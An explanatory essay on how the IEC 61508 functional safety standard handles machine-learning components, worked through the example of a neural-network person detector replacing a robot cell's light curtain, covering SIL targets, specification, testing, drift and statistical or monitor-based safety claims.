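# Why IEC 61508 functional safety struggles with machine learning components

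## How IEC 61508 assures software, and what its tables say about artificial intelligence

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people from hazards. Certification companies assess safety sensors, controllers and valves against it, and committees for the process industry, machinery, railways and cars have based their own standards on it. The first edition began to appear in 1998, and the second was published in 2010. The standard has seven parts. Part 3 covers software, and Part 7 describes the techniques that Part 3 names.

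The standard grew out of an earlier argument about software. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, her lecture text at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, recounts that engineers built safety logic from electromechanical relays until the 1980s. When programmable controllers arrived, many of those engineers objected that program logic was harder to follow than relay wiring, that faults could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered them, and that methods for writing dependable code were immature. IEC 61508 allowed software in safety systems on condition that its developers follow a prescribed process. Learned models, programs whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters fitted to data, now face much the same objections, and the prescribed process fits them badly.

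### A robot that must stop

An industrial robot moves parts inside a marked zone and has to stop if a person steps in. The usual protection is a light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening. When a body interrupts a beam, a controller cuts the power to the robot's drives. Suppose the factory wants to replace the curtain with a camera and a neural network trained to detect people in the camera's images. When the network detects a person, the controller cuts the power as before. The network is a frozen model, so its parameters do not change while it is in service.

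Stopping the robot is a safety function, an action that achieves or maintains a safe state against a given hazard. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such protective systems working correctly. As Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, explains, the standard assumes that risk never reaches zero, and safety functions have to bring it down to a tolerable level. How dependably a function must work decides its safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades with 4 the strictest. Each grade corresponds to a band of permitted failure:

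| SIL | Probability of failing when needed (less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

An emergency valve that a plant needs once in several years falls under the per-demand column, where a value of 0.005 (SIL 2) means one failure in 200 demands. People walk into robot cells far more often than once a year, so the robot falls under the hourly column. If the risk analysis gives the robot's stop function SIL 2, that function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation.

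Replacing the curtain with a camera does not change that target. Braband and Schäbe, of the train maker Siemens Mobility and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, point out in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box. The SIL depends on what happens if the box fails, whatever is inside it. Only the rules for showing that the box meets its SIL may depend on the technology.

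### Numbers for hardware, procedures for software

A light curtain can fail because a receiver wears out, which is a random hardware failure. Nobody knows which receiver will fail, or when, but manufacturers know from experience how often such parts do. Engineers can add up the failure rates of all the parts whose failure would leave the robot running, and compare the total with the band.

A mistake in the controller's program, by contrast, causes a failure every time a particular case comes up and never otherwise. For example, the programmer may have forgotten the case where two beams break at the same instant. A new unit with the same program has the same mistake. The standard calls this a systematic failure, defined as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove. All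 software failures count as systematic. How often the mistake does harm depends on how often the triggering case comes up, and nobody knows that frequency for a mistake that hasn't been found.

Lundteigen gives this as part of the reason the standard has SILs as well as failure probabilities. The probabilities leave out some kinds of failure, and they give an engineer little guidance on how to write a program or which tools to use. The SIL addresses this by setting how much effort and strictness the work needs.

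Part 3 therefore prescribes how people must develop the software. The 61508 Association (2023), a body based in Britain that publishes assessment templates, breaks the 2010 text into 45 items for an assessor to check, from quality management through specification, design, integration and validation to later modifications. The safety requirements must be precise and unambiguous, and each must trace back to a requirement on the whole system. The validation plan must list the input signals, with their sequences and values, and the expected output signals, which an engineer can do for a light curtain.

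At each step the developer also picks techniques from tables in Annexes A and B. Every technique has a grade for every SIL. A December 1997 draft of Part 3 from the IEC (1997) defines the grades as follows:

- HR: highly recommended. A developer who leaves the technique out has to explain why during safety planning and agree the explanation with the assessor.
- R: recommended, less strongly than HR.
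- A dash: no recommendation for or against.
- NR: positively not recommended. A developer who uses the technique anyway has to explain why during safety planning and agree the explanation with the assessor.

So NR doesn't prohibit a technique, but the developer must justify using it, just as they must justify omitting an HR technique. Omron, the automation manufacturer, describes the same rule for the tables in Part 2, which covers hardware. Meeting this requirement can still be hard, because the developer has to raise the matter early and the assessor may refuse. The assessor must also be more independent at higher SILs. An independent person can be enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires a separate organisation.

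The tables are also less definitive than a checklist. According to a note in the draft, choosing techniques from them does not by itself guarantee the required integrity, and the drafters wrote that they could give no algorithm for combining techniques correctly in every application. The guide to the assessment template, the 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), lets developers use alternative techniques that "meet the spirit" of the standard if the assessor finds them appropriate for the SIL. This leaves room to argue for or against any new technology.

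### The entry on artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence appears in Table A.2, which lists techniques for designing the software's architecture. Item 5 reads "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Its grades in the 1997 draft, beside some of its neighbours, were these:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection and diagnosis | – | R | HR | HR |
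| Safety bag (an independent monitor) | – | R | R | R |
| Graceful degradation | R | R | HR | HR |
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR |

The 2010 edition kept the grades for artificial intelligence: no recommendation at SIL 1, NR from SIL 2 up.

Part 7 describes the technique in clause C.3.9 of the 2010 edition and clause C.3.12 of the 2000 edition. The older text is available online as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), a reprint of the 2000 edition in which C.3.9 covers re-running code after a fault. The description of artificial intelligence that Braband and Schäbe quote from the 2010 edition is almost identical to the one in the 2000 edition.

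The stated aim in the 2000 text is "to react to possible hazards in a very flexible way", through a mix of methods, process models and some on-line analysis of safety and reliability. According to the description, AI-based systems may help to forecast faults from trends, correct them, and support maintenance and supervision, and they can do so efficiently because "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications and checked against these". The drafters also expected better specifications, since the approach might avoid mistakes people make when they write a specification with a particular design already in mind.

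This entry describes an expert system, a program that reasons with explicit rules written by people. Its two references confirm this. One is a 1986 conference paper on automatic programming and exception handling, and the other is a 1989 textbook by Luger and Stubblefield with "Expert Systems" in its title. The entry does not mention training data or fitted parameters. The drafters valued artificial intelligence for having rules that an engineer can check against the specification, which a trained neural network does not have.

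Part 7 describes the technique favourably, and the entry does not explain the negative grade, but a note refers to the clause on error-correcting codes. That clause warns that a safety-related system should normally discard faulty data rather than try to repair it, because only some errors can be corrected properly. Suppose one receiver in the light curtain starts sending nonsensical data. A conventional controller treats this as a fault and stops the robot. A fault-correcting expert system might infer that the receiver has broken, reconstruct the missing beam from its neighbours and keep the robot moving. If the inference is wrong, the robot keeps moving with a person inside the guarded area.

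### Does the entry cover machine learning?

Many practitioners read item 5 as applying to AI in general. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises the guidance as a recommendation against AI above SIL 1. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, write that current functional safety standards do not recommend AI, including machine learning. Lundteigen goes further, telling students that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI.

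Read literally, item 5 is much narrower and grades only one use of AI, the correction of faults while the system runs. Braband and Schäbe write that AI built into the control system itself would not be a reaction to a fault in that system, and "it would be a feature". *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger, Martinez and colleagues, 2021), a report for the German Informatics Society, similarly describes item 5 as concerning AI functions for error correction, and adds that IEC 61508 does not yet consider the specifics of AI systems.

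The wording and layout of the table favour the literal reading. Items 1 to 6 are nearly all ways of detecting, surviving or recovering from faults. According to the IEC draft, the ranking in the architecture table measures how effectively a technique controls faults that remain in the software and show up during execution. A network that looks for people in camera images is not a technique for controlling such faults, so a grade on that scale has no clear meaning for it.

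The row for the safety bag gives a little more evidence that the drafters did not mean to keep all AI out of safety software. A safety bag is an independent computer that monitors the main one and keeps it from doing anything unsafe. The drafters recommended it from SIL 2 up, and in the 2000 text they cited a conference paper for it called "Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety", though citing the paper does not endorse every method in it. A committee that wants to grade machine learning can also name it, as one now has in a railway software standard.

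C.3.9 in Part 7 describes the same technique that Table A.2 in Part 3 marks NR. The Analog Devices post quotes a remark from that description, that AI may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way", and takes it as a sign of hope, but the remark does not change the NR grade.

A better case for the broad reading rests on the reason for the grade. If the drafters distrusted AI that only steps in after a fault, they had more reason to distrust AI that decides whether the robot stops. According to Braband and Schäbe, the grade reflects the concern that AI fault correction would make the control system unpredictable, when the standard requires a predictable one. The argument has some force as a guess at what the drafters would have thought, but the table still contains no grade for AI used this way. The unpredictability that worried them also came from a system changing its own behaviour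 in response to a fault, whereas a frozen network computes the same function every day. Any unpredictability in a frozen network comes from the difficulty of foreseeing how it will respond to a picture unlike those it learned from, which item 5 does not address.

Lundteigen bases her case on a table of desirable properties in Annex C of Part 3, not on item 5. She thinks AI makes four of these properties hard to achieve: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour. This is a serious objection to the camera. But Annex C is only informative, and the standard does not prohibit AI just because these properties are, in her words, "difficult to achieve".

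### Learning in service

The next row, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same grades but can be extended to machine learning in a different way. Part 7 describes it as a way to keep a system working despite an internal fault. The system detects that a physical resource has failed and maps its functions onto the remaining resources. Morikawa and Matsubara connect this with learning. They attribute the negative grade on AI to "its dynamic reconfiguration" and list repeated learning among the things they believe current standards disallow.

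A frozen model does not count as dynamic reconfiguration, since all of its learning took place before the factory installed it. A network that kept adjusting its parameters at the robot cell would fit the Part 7 description only by analogy, because nothing has broken and no function moves to other hardware. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a word-for-word adoption of the informative report ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives this analogy some official support. It treats learning by an individual robot as dynamic reconfiguration of the network's weights, and distinguishes it from regular updates made through a managed process. It also states that both rows are under review. A factory that retrains its network offline and installs the new version through the standard's modification procedure therefore stays outside the dynamic reconfiguration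 row, whether the row is read literally or by analogy.

### Where this leaves the camera

The standard does not ban machine learning above SIL 1. Item 5 does not cover the frozen person detector at SIL 2, because the detector performs the safety function itself. The row would apply if the designers gave a network a second task, such as filling in the part of the picture that a faulty sensor had lost so that the robot could carry on. Even then, the NR rating would not prohibit the network, but the designers would have to justify its use to the assessor.

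The tables also have no row recommending the detector. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a workshop paper from a German research project on auditing AI, reports that safety standards do not consider machine learning for safety-relevant behaviour. This describes the situation more accurately than saying that the standards ban it. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, the British engineering institution, gives practical advice consistent with this. AI methods differ greatly from those that conventional standards recommend, and developers have to close the gap with alternative safety arguments, measured against the requirements and principles of the existing standards.

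The detector is therefore not exempt just because Table A.2 does not address it. It is still software in a SIL 2 safety function, so its developers must give the assessor an unambiguous specification and requirements that can be traced into the design. They must also use every technique that the other tables highly recommend, or justify each omission.

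## A person detector put through the standard's software requirements

The developers of the camera system have to take it through the same steps as the light curtain's program: specification, design, coding, testing and later modification. Much of the system is ordinary software that raises no new difficulty, including the code that reads the camera, the library routines that do the network's arithmetic, and the logic that cuts the power. The difficulty comes from the network's parameters, often millions of them, which determine whether the system detects a person in an image.

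TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, describes five problems with verifying and validating models of this kind. The models have no prior specification, engineers cannot separately check the safety measures for each hazard, tests cover too little, outputs seem unpredictable, and conditions drift away from those in the training data. More work can solve some of these problems but not others. Part of the specification problem comes from the task of recognising people and would exist with any technology.

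### Specification

According to the 61508 Association's guide for assessors, software safety requirements must be complete, precise and testable, and must cover every mode of operation. Structured language may be acceptable at SIL 2, and formal methods are highly recommended only at SIL 4. Under the guide, assessors should also look harder at any requirement that the developers have rewritten many times.

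A requirement about people is likely to be one of those. The top-level requirement is easy to write: if a person is in the zone, cut the power within a set number of milliseconds. The next level down is just as easy for the light curtain, because a person in the opening interrupts a beam. For the camera, the next level would have to state which arrangements of pixels show a person, including someone who is kneeling, wearing a hood or visible only by a forearm. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, calls it impossible to specify all combinations for pedestrians. Its example is detection algorithms that ignored a skateboard because it moved faster than the walkers in the training data.

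The developers of a learned model have labelled images and a loss function, the formula that scores the network's mistakes during training, instead of a specification. TR 5469 treats these as the specification's replacement and notes that they contain no individual statements to trace into the design. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) argues that a training set is not an adequate substitute. A specification covers every input of a given kind, while a training set covers only its own examples and may not represent the rest. Training isn't verification either, since it fits the network to those same examples.

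One reply is that nobody can fully specify a hand-written person detector either. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest that recognising pedestrians may be "inherently unspecifiable". They cite evidence that rules only partially define such human categories and that examples are needed too, and suggest that this kind of function may require machine learning. Completeness is contested for ordinary software as well. *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, a critique of Part 3, proposes checking every specification for relative completeness but acknowledges that there are various ideas of what this means.

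The reply is right about the top-level requirement, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. A hand-written detector might look for vertical edges and then for a round shape above them. Those rules wouldn't capture everything people mean by a person, but an engineer could specify each rule, trace it to a piece of code and test it. No detector can start from a complete definition of a person, but a learned one also lacks the intermediate requirements between "detect people" and its parameters.

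Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the requirement. Salay and Czarnecki propose a decision gate that requires developers to write a conventional program if they can fully specify the requirement and the program would do the job acceptably. Developers can't fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but they can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which also protects pedestrians. In the robot cell, this would mean stopping for any object, as the light curtain does, which wouldn't work if pallets have to enter while the robot runs.

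An example in TR 5469 changes the requirement in another way. A mobile warehouse robot uses a network only to estimate distances from camera images, and conventional code checks whether anything is too close. Distance is measurable, so the correct output is well defined, although the network may still get the distance to an unfamiliar object wrong.

If the word "person" has to stay, Salay and Czarnecki recommend the strongest partial specification the developers can write. It can include sufficient conditions (anything standing with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a pedestrian) and necessary ones (a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall). In the robot cell, a false alarm only stops production, while a missed person may get hurt, so only the sufficient condition matters for safety. But checking that condition against an image requires finding the arms and legs in it, which is much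 of the original problem.

Invariants avoid this. If F is the detector, I an image, and g a change that should make no difference, such as shifting the picture one pixel to the right, then for every image

F(g(I)) = F(I).

A tester can check this on any number of images without labelling them. The requirement is weak on its own, because a detector that misses the same person in both versions also meets it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes earlier work that used human vision to set the limits. If a change to the image doesn't affect people's performance, the detector should cope with it too.

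Other recent papers set numerical requirements. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) requires that any object classified as a pedestrian within a 30-metre cone ahead be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The paper translates this into a formal logic and monitors a detector against it in a driving simulator. As written, the requirement isn't violated when the network never classifies a person as a pedestrian. Developers can fix this in a simulator because they know where every pedestrian is, but they don't have the true positions in a running factory. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) also uses a simulator to state explicit safety requirements for a learned pedestrian detector and a conventional braking controller.

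*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) applies a similar method to aircraft. One of its requirements is that the system detect a runway incursion at the next time step with a probability above 0.99. This is precise and testable, as Part 3 requires, but it specifies how often the detector must be right, not the correct output for each image. Engineers would need statistical testing to show that a network meets it.

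### Design

Part 3 calls for a design made of simple modules with defined interfaces. The detector can be one such module, which takes an image and returns a yes or no. Salay and colleagues advise against training a single network to turn camera images directly into control commands, because this removes the modules that an assessor would examine. The detector itself contains no smaller modules with separate duties. TR 5469 suggests limiting the number of nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code, which keeps the network small but doesn't give its parts separate duties.

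Annex A of TR 5469, which goes through Part 3's technique tables row by row, calls stateless design "not appropriate" for AI and gives no reason. That judgement is wrong for this detector. A stateless program keeps nothing from one input to the next, so a tester can ignore earlier inputs. A frozen feedforward network, in which numbers pass once from input to output, keeps no state between images. The judgement would suit a network that carries a memory from frame to frame or keeps learning in service. Even if the developers want the robot to stop only after two positive frames in a row, a few lines of ordinary code can store the earlier result. The 61508 Association lists stateless or limited-state design among the techniques that support a claim of rigour, so the developers should claim it.

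A frozen neural network can be fully deterministic because its parameters stay the same, despite the more common objection that neural networks are not. Parallel processors may add the numbers in a varying order, which causes tiny rounding differences, but developers can fix the order. TR 5469 describes the algorithm as deterministic and says the outputs only seem probabilistic. Timing is predictable too, because a feedforward network does nearly the same amount of work on every image. This has some value in an assessment, since the 61508 Association gives a strictly defined schedule as its example of evidence for predictable behaviour.

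The detector's output for an image that nobody has tried is hard to predict because there are so many possible images and no readable rule groups them. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. A light curtain with 40 beams also has many possible inputs, about a trillion patterns of interrupted beams, but the rule "if any beam is interrupted, cut the power" covers them all, and an engineer can check that rule by reading it. Two images that look identical to a person can also get different answers from the detector. TR 5469 discusses this mainly as a form of attack but notes that sensor noise or a hardware fault might have a similar effect.

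Mathematical proof can help in part. At least for small networks, engineers can prove that small changes to a particular image leave the answer unchanged. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that formally verifying deep networks is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Better tools may extend such proofs to larger networks, but proving that the answer stays the same doesn't show that it is right, so the specification problem would remain.

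### Coding and tools

The row-by-row reading in TR 5469 separates the code libraries that run a network from the trained model itself. Its main verdicts are these:

| Technique in Part 3 | Verdict in the annex |
|---|---|
| Black-box testing, performance testing, configuration management | Applicable |
| Coding standards, strongly typed languages | Applicable to the libraries, very difficult for the model |
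| Static analysis | Applicable to the libraries, harder and less informative for the model |
| Formal proof | Possible for portions, hardly for the whole |
| Tracing system requirements to software requirements | Sometimes difficult, because the model's requirements are hard to define |
| Stateless design | Not appropriate |

The annex is lenient in places. It accepts tracing from the software specification to the architecture without comment, although it says elsewhere that the specification may be hard to write. A note limits the annex to AI elements that existing safety standards can already handle, but many rows discuss neural networks, and TR 5469 places the network in its own warehouse robot example outside that group.

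The split matters for code review, which the 61508 Association treats as mandatory at every SIL. It expects code that people can read and understand. A reviewer can read the routine that multiplies two tables of numbers, but could learn almost nothing from the numbers themselves about which people the detector misses.

The same problem affects tools. Part 3 has a strict class, T3, for tools whose output can end up in the safety system's code or data. A training program belongs to this class because it produces the network's parameters. Developers need evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its documentation. That requirement works well for a compiler, because a correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source code. But a training program can conform to its documentation and still produce a network that misses people.

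Some of the mismatch also applies to other software. In its 2025 report on object-oriented software, the IEC observes that several statements in Part 3 seem to exclude object-oriented languages, which it describes as state of the art. The detailed coding tables are in Annex B, which the IEC labels informative, so developers have some room to meet the tables' purpose by other means.

The best-known count of the mismatch comes from Salay and colleagues, who examined the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, the automotive standard derived from IEC 61508. Its software part listed 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual software units, and the researchers judged how well those 34 suited a learned component. About 40% did not apply, including a ban on using a variable name more than once, which has no meaning for a neural network. Others needed adapting, such as walk-throughs, in which people step through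 the code together. Some applied directly, including fault injection, where a tester breaks links in the network or changes its parameters at random.

The 40% is a count of techniques, not a measure of lost safety. Nothing is lost when a rule about variable names doesn't apply to a component without variables. The follow-up by Salay and Czarnecki is more informative, because it traces the losses to their causes. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and calculated what share would remain usable:

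| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

The person detector has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable model, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods would still be usable. A partial specification would recover some of the others. These figures are for ISO 26262 and aren't a score under IEC 61508, but the two standards rely on similar methods.

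### Testing

Black-box testing still works well for the detector because people can judge the results. Someone looking at a test image can usually tell whether it shows a person, even if they couldn't write down the rule they used.

Structural coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests have run, works badly for a neural network. The 61508 Association expects tests to execute every statement from SIL 2 up, every branch from SIL 3 up and every relevant combination of conditions at SIL 4. In ordinary software the branches roughly correspond to the cases in the problem, so an untested branch often means an untested case. A neural network's code has almost no branches and its structure doesn't reflect the cases, so a single photograph of an empty floor can execute every statement. The detector therefore meets the SIL 2 criterion at once, but coverage doesn't measure whether it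 can find people, however much testing is done.

Developers can measure coverage of the situations instead. TR 5469 includes checks on whether the data include every hazardous scenario from the risk analysis, cover the reasonable variations of each, and are numerous and diverse enough, and on whether the results stay stable under small changes. If the developers choose lighting, posture, clothing and position, with five values each, there are 625 combinations, but 25 well-chosen ones contain every pair of values. The report mentions this pairwise coverage as a measure for medium-level requirements. It is a workable substitute, but it depends on people listing the right attributes. If nobody lists speed, for example, the tests will miss a worker riding through the cell on a trolley.

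The target SIL also affects how serious these gaps are. Annex C of Part 3, as reproduced by the 61508 Association, has an informal scale of rigour. For SIL 1 and 2 it suggests a minimum level, with field trials and black-box testing based on judgement as examples. From SIL 3 it calls for objective acceptance criteria where available. The detector's developers can plausibly reach the lower level, but they still have to show that the stop function meets its permitted failure rate.

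### Modification and drift

Under Part 3 a software change starts with an authorised request and an impact analysis, which identifies the modules affected and the tests to repeat. If the light curtain's program forgot the case of two beams breaking at once, an engineer can add it and show that the code for a single beam has not changed.

A network has no such separation. Suppose the detector misses 40 of 1,000 test images of crouching workers and 5 of 1,000 images of workers half hidden by a pallet. The developers add several thousand pictures of crouching people and retrain. The new version misses 8 of the crouching workers and 19 of the half-hidden ones. Total misses have fallen from 45 to 27, but the detector now misses almost four times as many half-hidden workers. This can happen because every picture adjusts the same parameters and training reduces the total loss. If most of the new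 pictures show whole bodies on an open floor, the network may come to depend more on outlines that a pallet hides.

TR 5469 calls this the non-separability of system behaviour, meaning that data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others. Developers can catch the effect by keeping a separate test set for each hazard and rejecting any version that does worse on one of them. The standard already provides for revalidating the complete system after a change, so the gap is largely the extra work this takes. But developers can no longer argue that an untouched part needs no new evidence, and performance on a hazard with only a few test images may get worse without anyone noticing.

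Salay and colleagues note that retraining can produce a different network even on the same data, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. Developers can make a training run repeatable by fixing its random choices, but this doesn't help once the data change.

Drift is harder to fit into the procedure, because the software stays the same and nobody files a change request. The factory might install new lamps, replace the camera or issue winter coats, so that the images differ from those used in training. TR 5469 calls this data drift. It also describes concept drift, in which the right answer for the same input changes, for example because a faster machine needs a larger safe distance. New coats don't affect a light curtain's beams, but the curtain may also need to be further away if the machine gets faster.

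The report recommends planning for such events from the start, with a list of foreseeable triggers and a protocol for changing the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) likewise assumes that the environment changes throughout a system's life, and examines detectors that flag inputs unlike the training data. Monitoring and planned retests make drift manageable in practice. Deciding which triggers to list remains difficult, because nobody wrote down which features of an image the network depends on.

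## Two ways to claim a safety integrity level for the detector

The developers can't trace the detector's behaviour to a full specification, but they still need a case for SIL 2. They can measure how often the network misses people and argue that the rate is low enough. Alternatively, they can add a conventional device that stops the robot when the network fails, and base the claim on that device.

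### Charging the network's mistakes to the failure budget

Braband and Schäbe propose a statistical claim. They see a trained network as a statistical model, like a straight line fitted to points on a graph but with far more parameters. Just as the line misses some points, a trained classifier gets some cases wrong. They would treat these errors as random failures and count them, together with hardware failures, toward the failure probability that the SIL permits. Normally only hardware failures count toward that limit.

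Their example is a device that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured value. The values in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and anything above a cut-off counts as "right". Suppose left objects average 10 with a standard deviation of 1. With a cut-off at 12, the device sorts about 2.3% of them wrongly. In practice the developers only have estimates of the average and the standard deviation from a sample. Braband and Schäbe therefore calculate with a pessimistic value for each, and add the probability that the true value is even worse. A SIL 1 function may fail on at most 0.1 of demands. They give 0.05 of this to the hardware and split the rest:

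0.05 = 0.025 (wrong sorting) + 2 × 0.0125 (two estimates that may be off).

This works because the example assumes a bell curve, which is why the paper calls the example academic. A few hundred objects are enough to estimate the curve, which then gives the probability of errors too rare to appear in the sample. Nobody has a comparable formula for pictures of people, so the detector's developers would have to count actual misses.

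The proposal departs from the standard's rule that all software failures are systematic. Braband and Schäbe justify this by citing the "random behavior of the software itself". But a frozen network is deterministic, and the randomness comes from who walks in, what they are wearing and how the scene is lit. It's more accurate to call the network's misses systematic failures with random triggers, like the forgotten case in the light curtain's program. It still makes sense to measure how often the triggers occur.

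TR 5469 seems to take this middle position. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition repeats two of Braband and Schäbe's three steps almost word for word, which are to analyse the model and then treat it as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour, but it omits the step that draws on the budget for random failures. It also notes that statistics give only a confidence interval for the error rate on a given mix of inputs, not a hard upper limit.

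### How many tests it takes

IEC 61508 already allows some use of this kind of evidence. Annex D of Part 7, in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint of the 2000 edition, explains how to judge software by a record of runs without failure. The annex is informative and covers software that already exists, particularly operating systems, libraries and compilers. Under it, software built to SIL 1 might qualify for SIL 2 after enough successful operation. The drafters didn't have newly trained networks in mind, but the mathematics doesn't depend on how the software was made.

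If the detector misses each person with probability p, the chance that it misses none of n independent people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers choose n so that this chance is at most 5%. If they then see no misses, they can say with 95% confidence that the true miss probability is below p. The required n is about 3/p. It is 299 people for a p of 0.01, 2,995 for 0.001 and 29,956 for 0.0001.

The same rule works for hours. To show fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the robot's SIL 2 limit, takes about 3 million hours without one, or 342 years for a single cell. The annex's own table is ten times stricter, because it uses the demanding end of each SIL band:

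| SIL | Demands without failure (95% confidence) | Hours without failure (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3 million |
| 2 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 3 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion |

Braband and Schäbe give 300 million hours for SIL 4, which is enough only for the least demanding end of that band. They conclude that developers will rarely accumulate that many. This is too pessimistic for a product that sells well, since 1,000 robot cells would collect 3 million hours in about four months. The annex lets developers add up hours from several sites if the software version is identical, the inputs are similar and users reliably report failures.

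Before a product is on sale, its developers have to stage the tests. Morikawa and Matsubara take a formula for this from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for safety sensors. If L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D the number of demands per hour, the probability P of a correct response must satisfy

P > 1 − L/D.

If one person enters each hour, the detector must miss fewer than one in a million to meet SIL 2. Showing this takes 3 million staged entries. At one entry every 30 seconds, day and night, the tests would take almost three years. Tests for SIL 1 would take about three and a half months, which a determined company could manage.

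A good detector can also fail such a test. One that misses 1 person in 10,000 is ten times better than a limit of 1 in 1,000, yet it has a 26% chance of missing at least one of the 2,995 people. The annex's formula assumes no failures. Other formulas allow one failure, but the testers then need about 4,740 people.

Morikawa and Matsubara's worked example needs fewer tests because they assume that the errors of their distance-measuring network follow a bell curve. For SIL 3 they require a success probability of 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which would take about 120 million trials to show by counting failures. On a bell curve, this probability corresponds to a limit between five and six standard deviations from the average. A few thousand measurements will rarely include an error beyond four standard deviations, so the claim depends on assuming that the errors still follow the curve where there are no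 data.

Annex D has two other methods, and neither suits images. One spreads tests evenly over all possible inputs. With two input variables and an accuracy of 1%, that takes 10,000 tests, and each further variable multiplies the number by 100. A picture with 10,000 pixels would need 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ tests. The other method calculates the chance that random runs have covered every property of a program, for example 4,000 properties in 75,000 runs. It requires counting the properties, which is hard for a detector without a full specification.

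### When the numbers count

The arithmetic holds only under conditions that the annex lists, and a camera system can easily violate them.

The tests must be independent with respect to the cause of failure. If the camera films one worker for ten seconds at 30 frames a second, it produces 300 images but only one demand. If the network misses him in one frame because of his grey jacket, it will probably miss him in most of the others.

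The tests must also have the same mix of situations as the factory, and later drift in that mix can invalidate a correct test result. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 20 crouching people and nobody else, and 1% of the people who enter are crouching. Its overall miss rate is 0.0005, within a limit of 0.001. If the factory then installs a low conveyor and half the people who enter crouch, the miss rate rises to 0.025, 25 times the limit, although the network hasn't changed.

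TR 5469 suggests adding extra examples of rare but serious events, so that their share of the tests reflects risk rather than frequency. This is sensible for finding faults, but the tests then no longer match real use, so the testers would have to reweight the results before they could state a failure rate.

Fixed test catalogues can also make test results unrepresentative of real use. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) warn that a network could memorise a standard test object, such as the black cylinder used to check a sensor's detection capability. They suggest that certifiers use representative test data unknown to the developer.

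Someone also has to notice every failure. In a staged test the testers know when a person is in the zone, but in service a miss goes unnoticed unless someone gets hurt or another sensor records the person. Millions of hours without a reported accident are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, because the robot may often have been somewhere else when the network missed someone.

Finally, the software has to stay the same. Morikawa and Matsubara say a claim based on past use requires the same program file and the same processor, and they rule out retraining. If the detector misses someone in month eleven, the developers will want to retrain it, but the new version starts with zero hours. The old record may support an argument that the new version is similar, but its hours don't count in the formula.

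### Letting a conventional device carry the claim

For most critical uses, Braband and Schäbe recommend a simpler approach, in which a conventional system with the required SIL checks the network's decisions and blocks dangerous ones. Morikawa and Matsubara's monitor design works the same way. Developers build the monitor to the SIL originally assigned to the network, and the network then counts as not safety-related. They must also show that the monitor and the network are independent enough that no single cause disables both and a failure in one can't spread to the other.

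TR 5469 describes three arrangements:

- Switching: a monitor looks for abnormal inputs, outputs or activity inside the network, and hands over to a simple backup, which may just cut the power.
- Supervision: a conventional function keeps the network's output within safe limits.
- Redundancy: several channels do the same job, and a voter or similar logic combines their answers.

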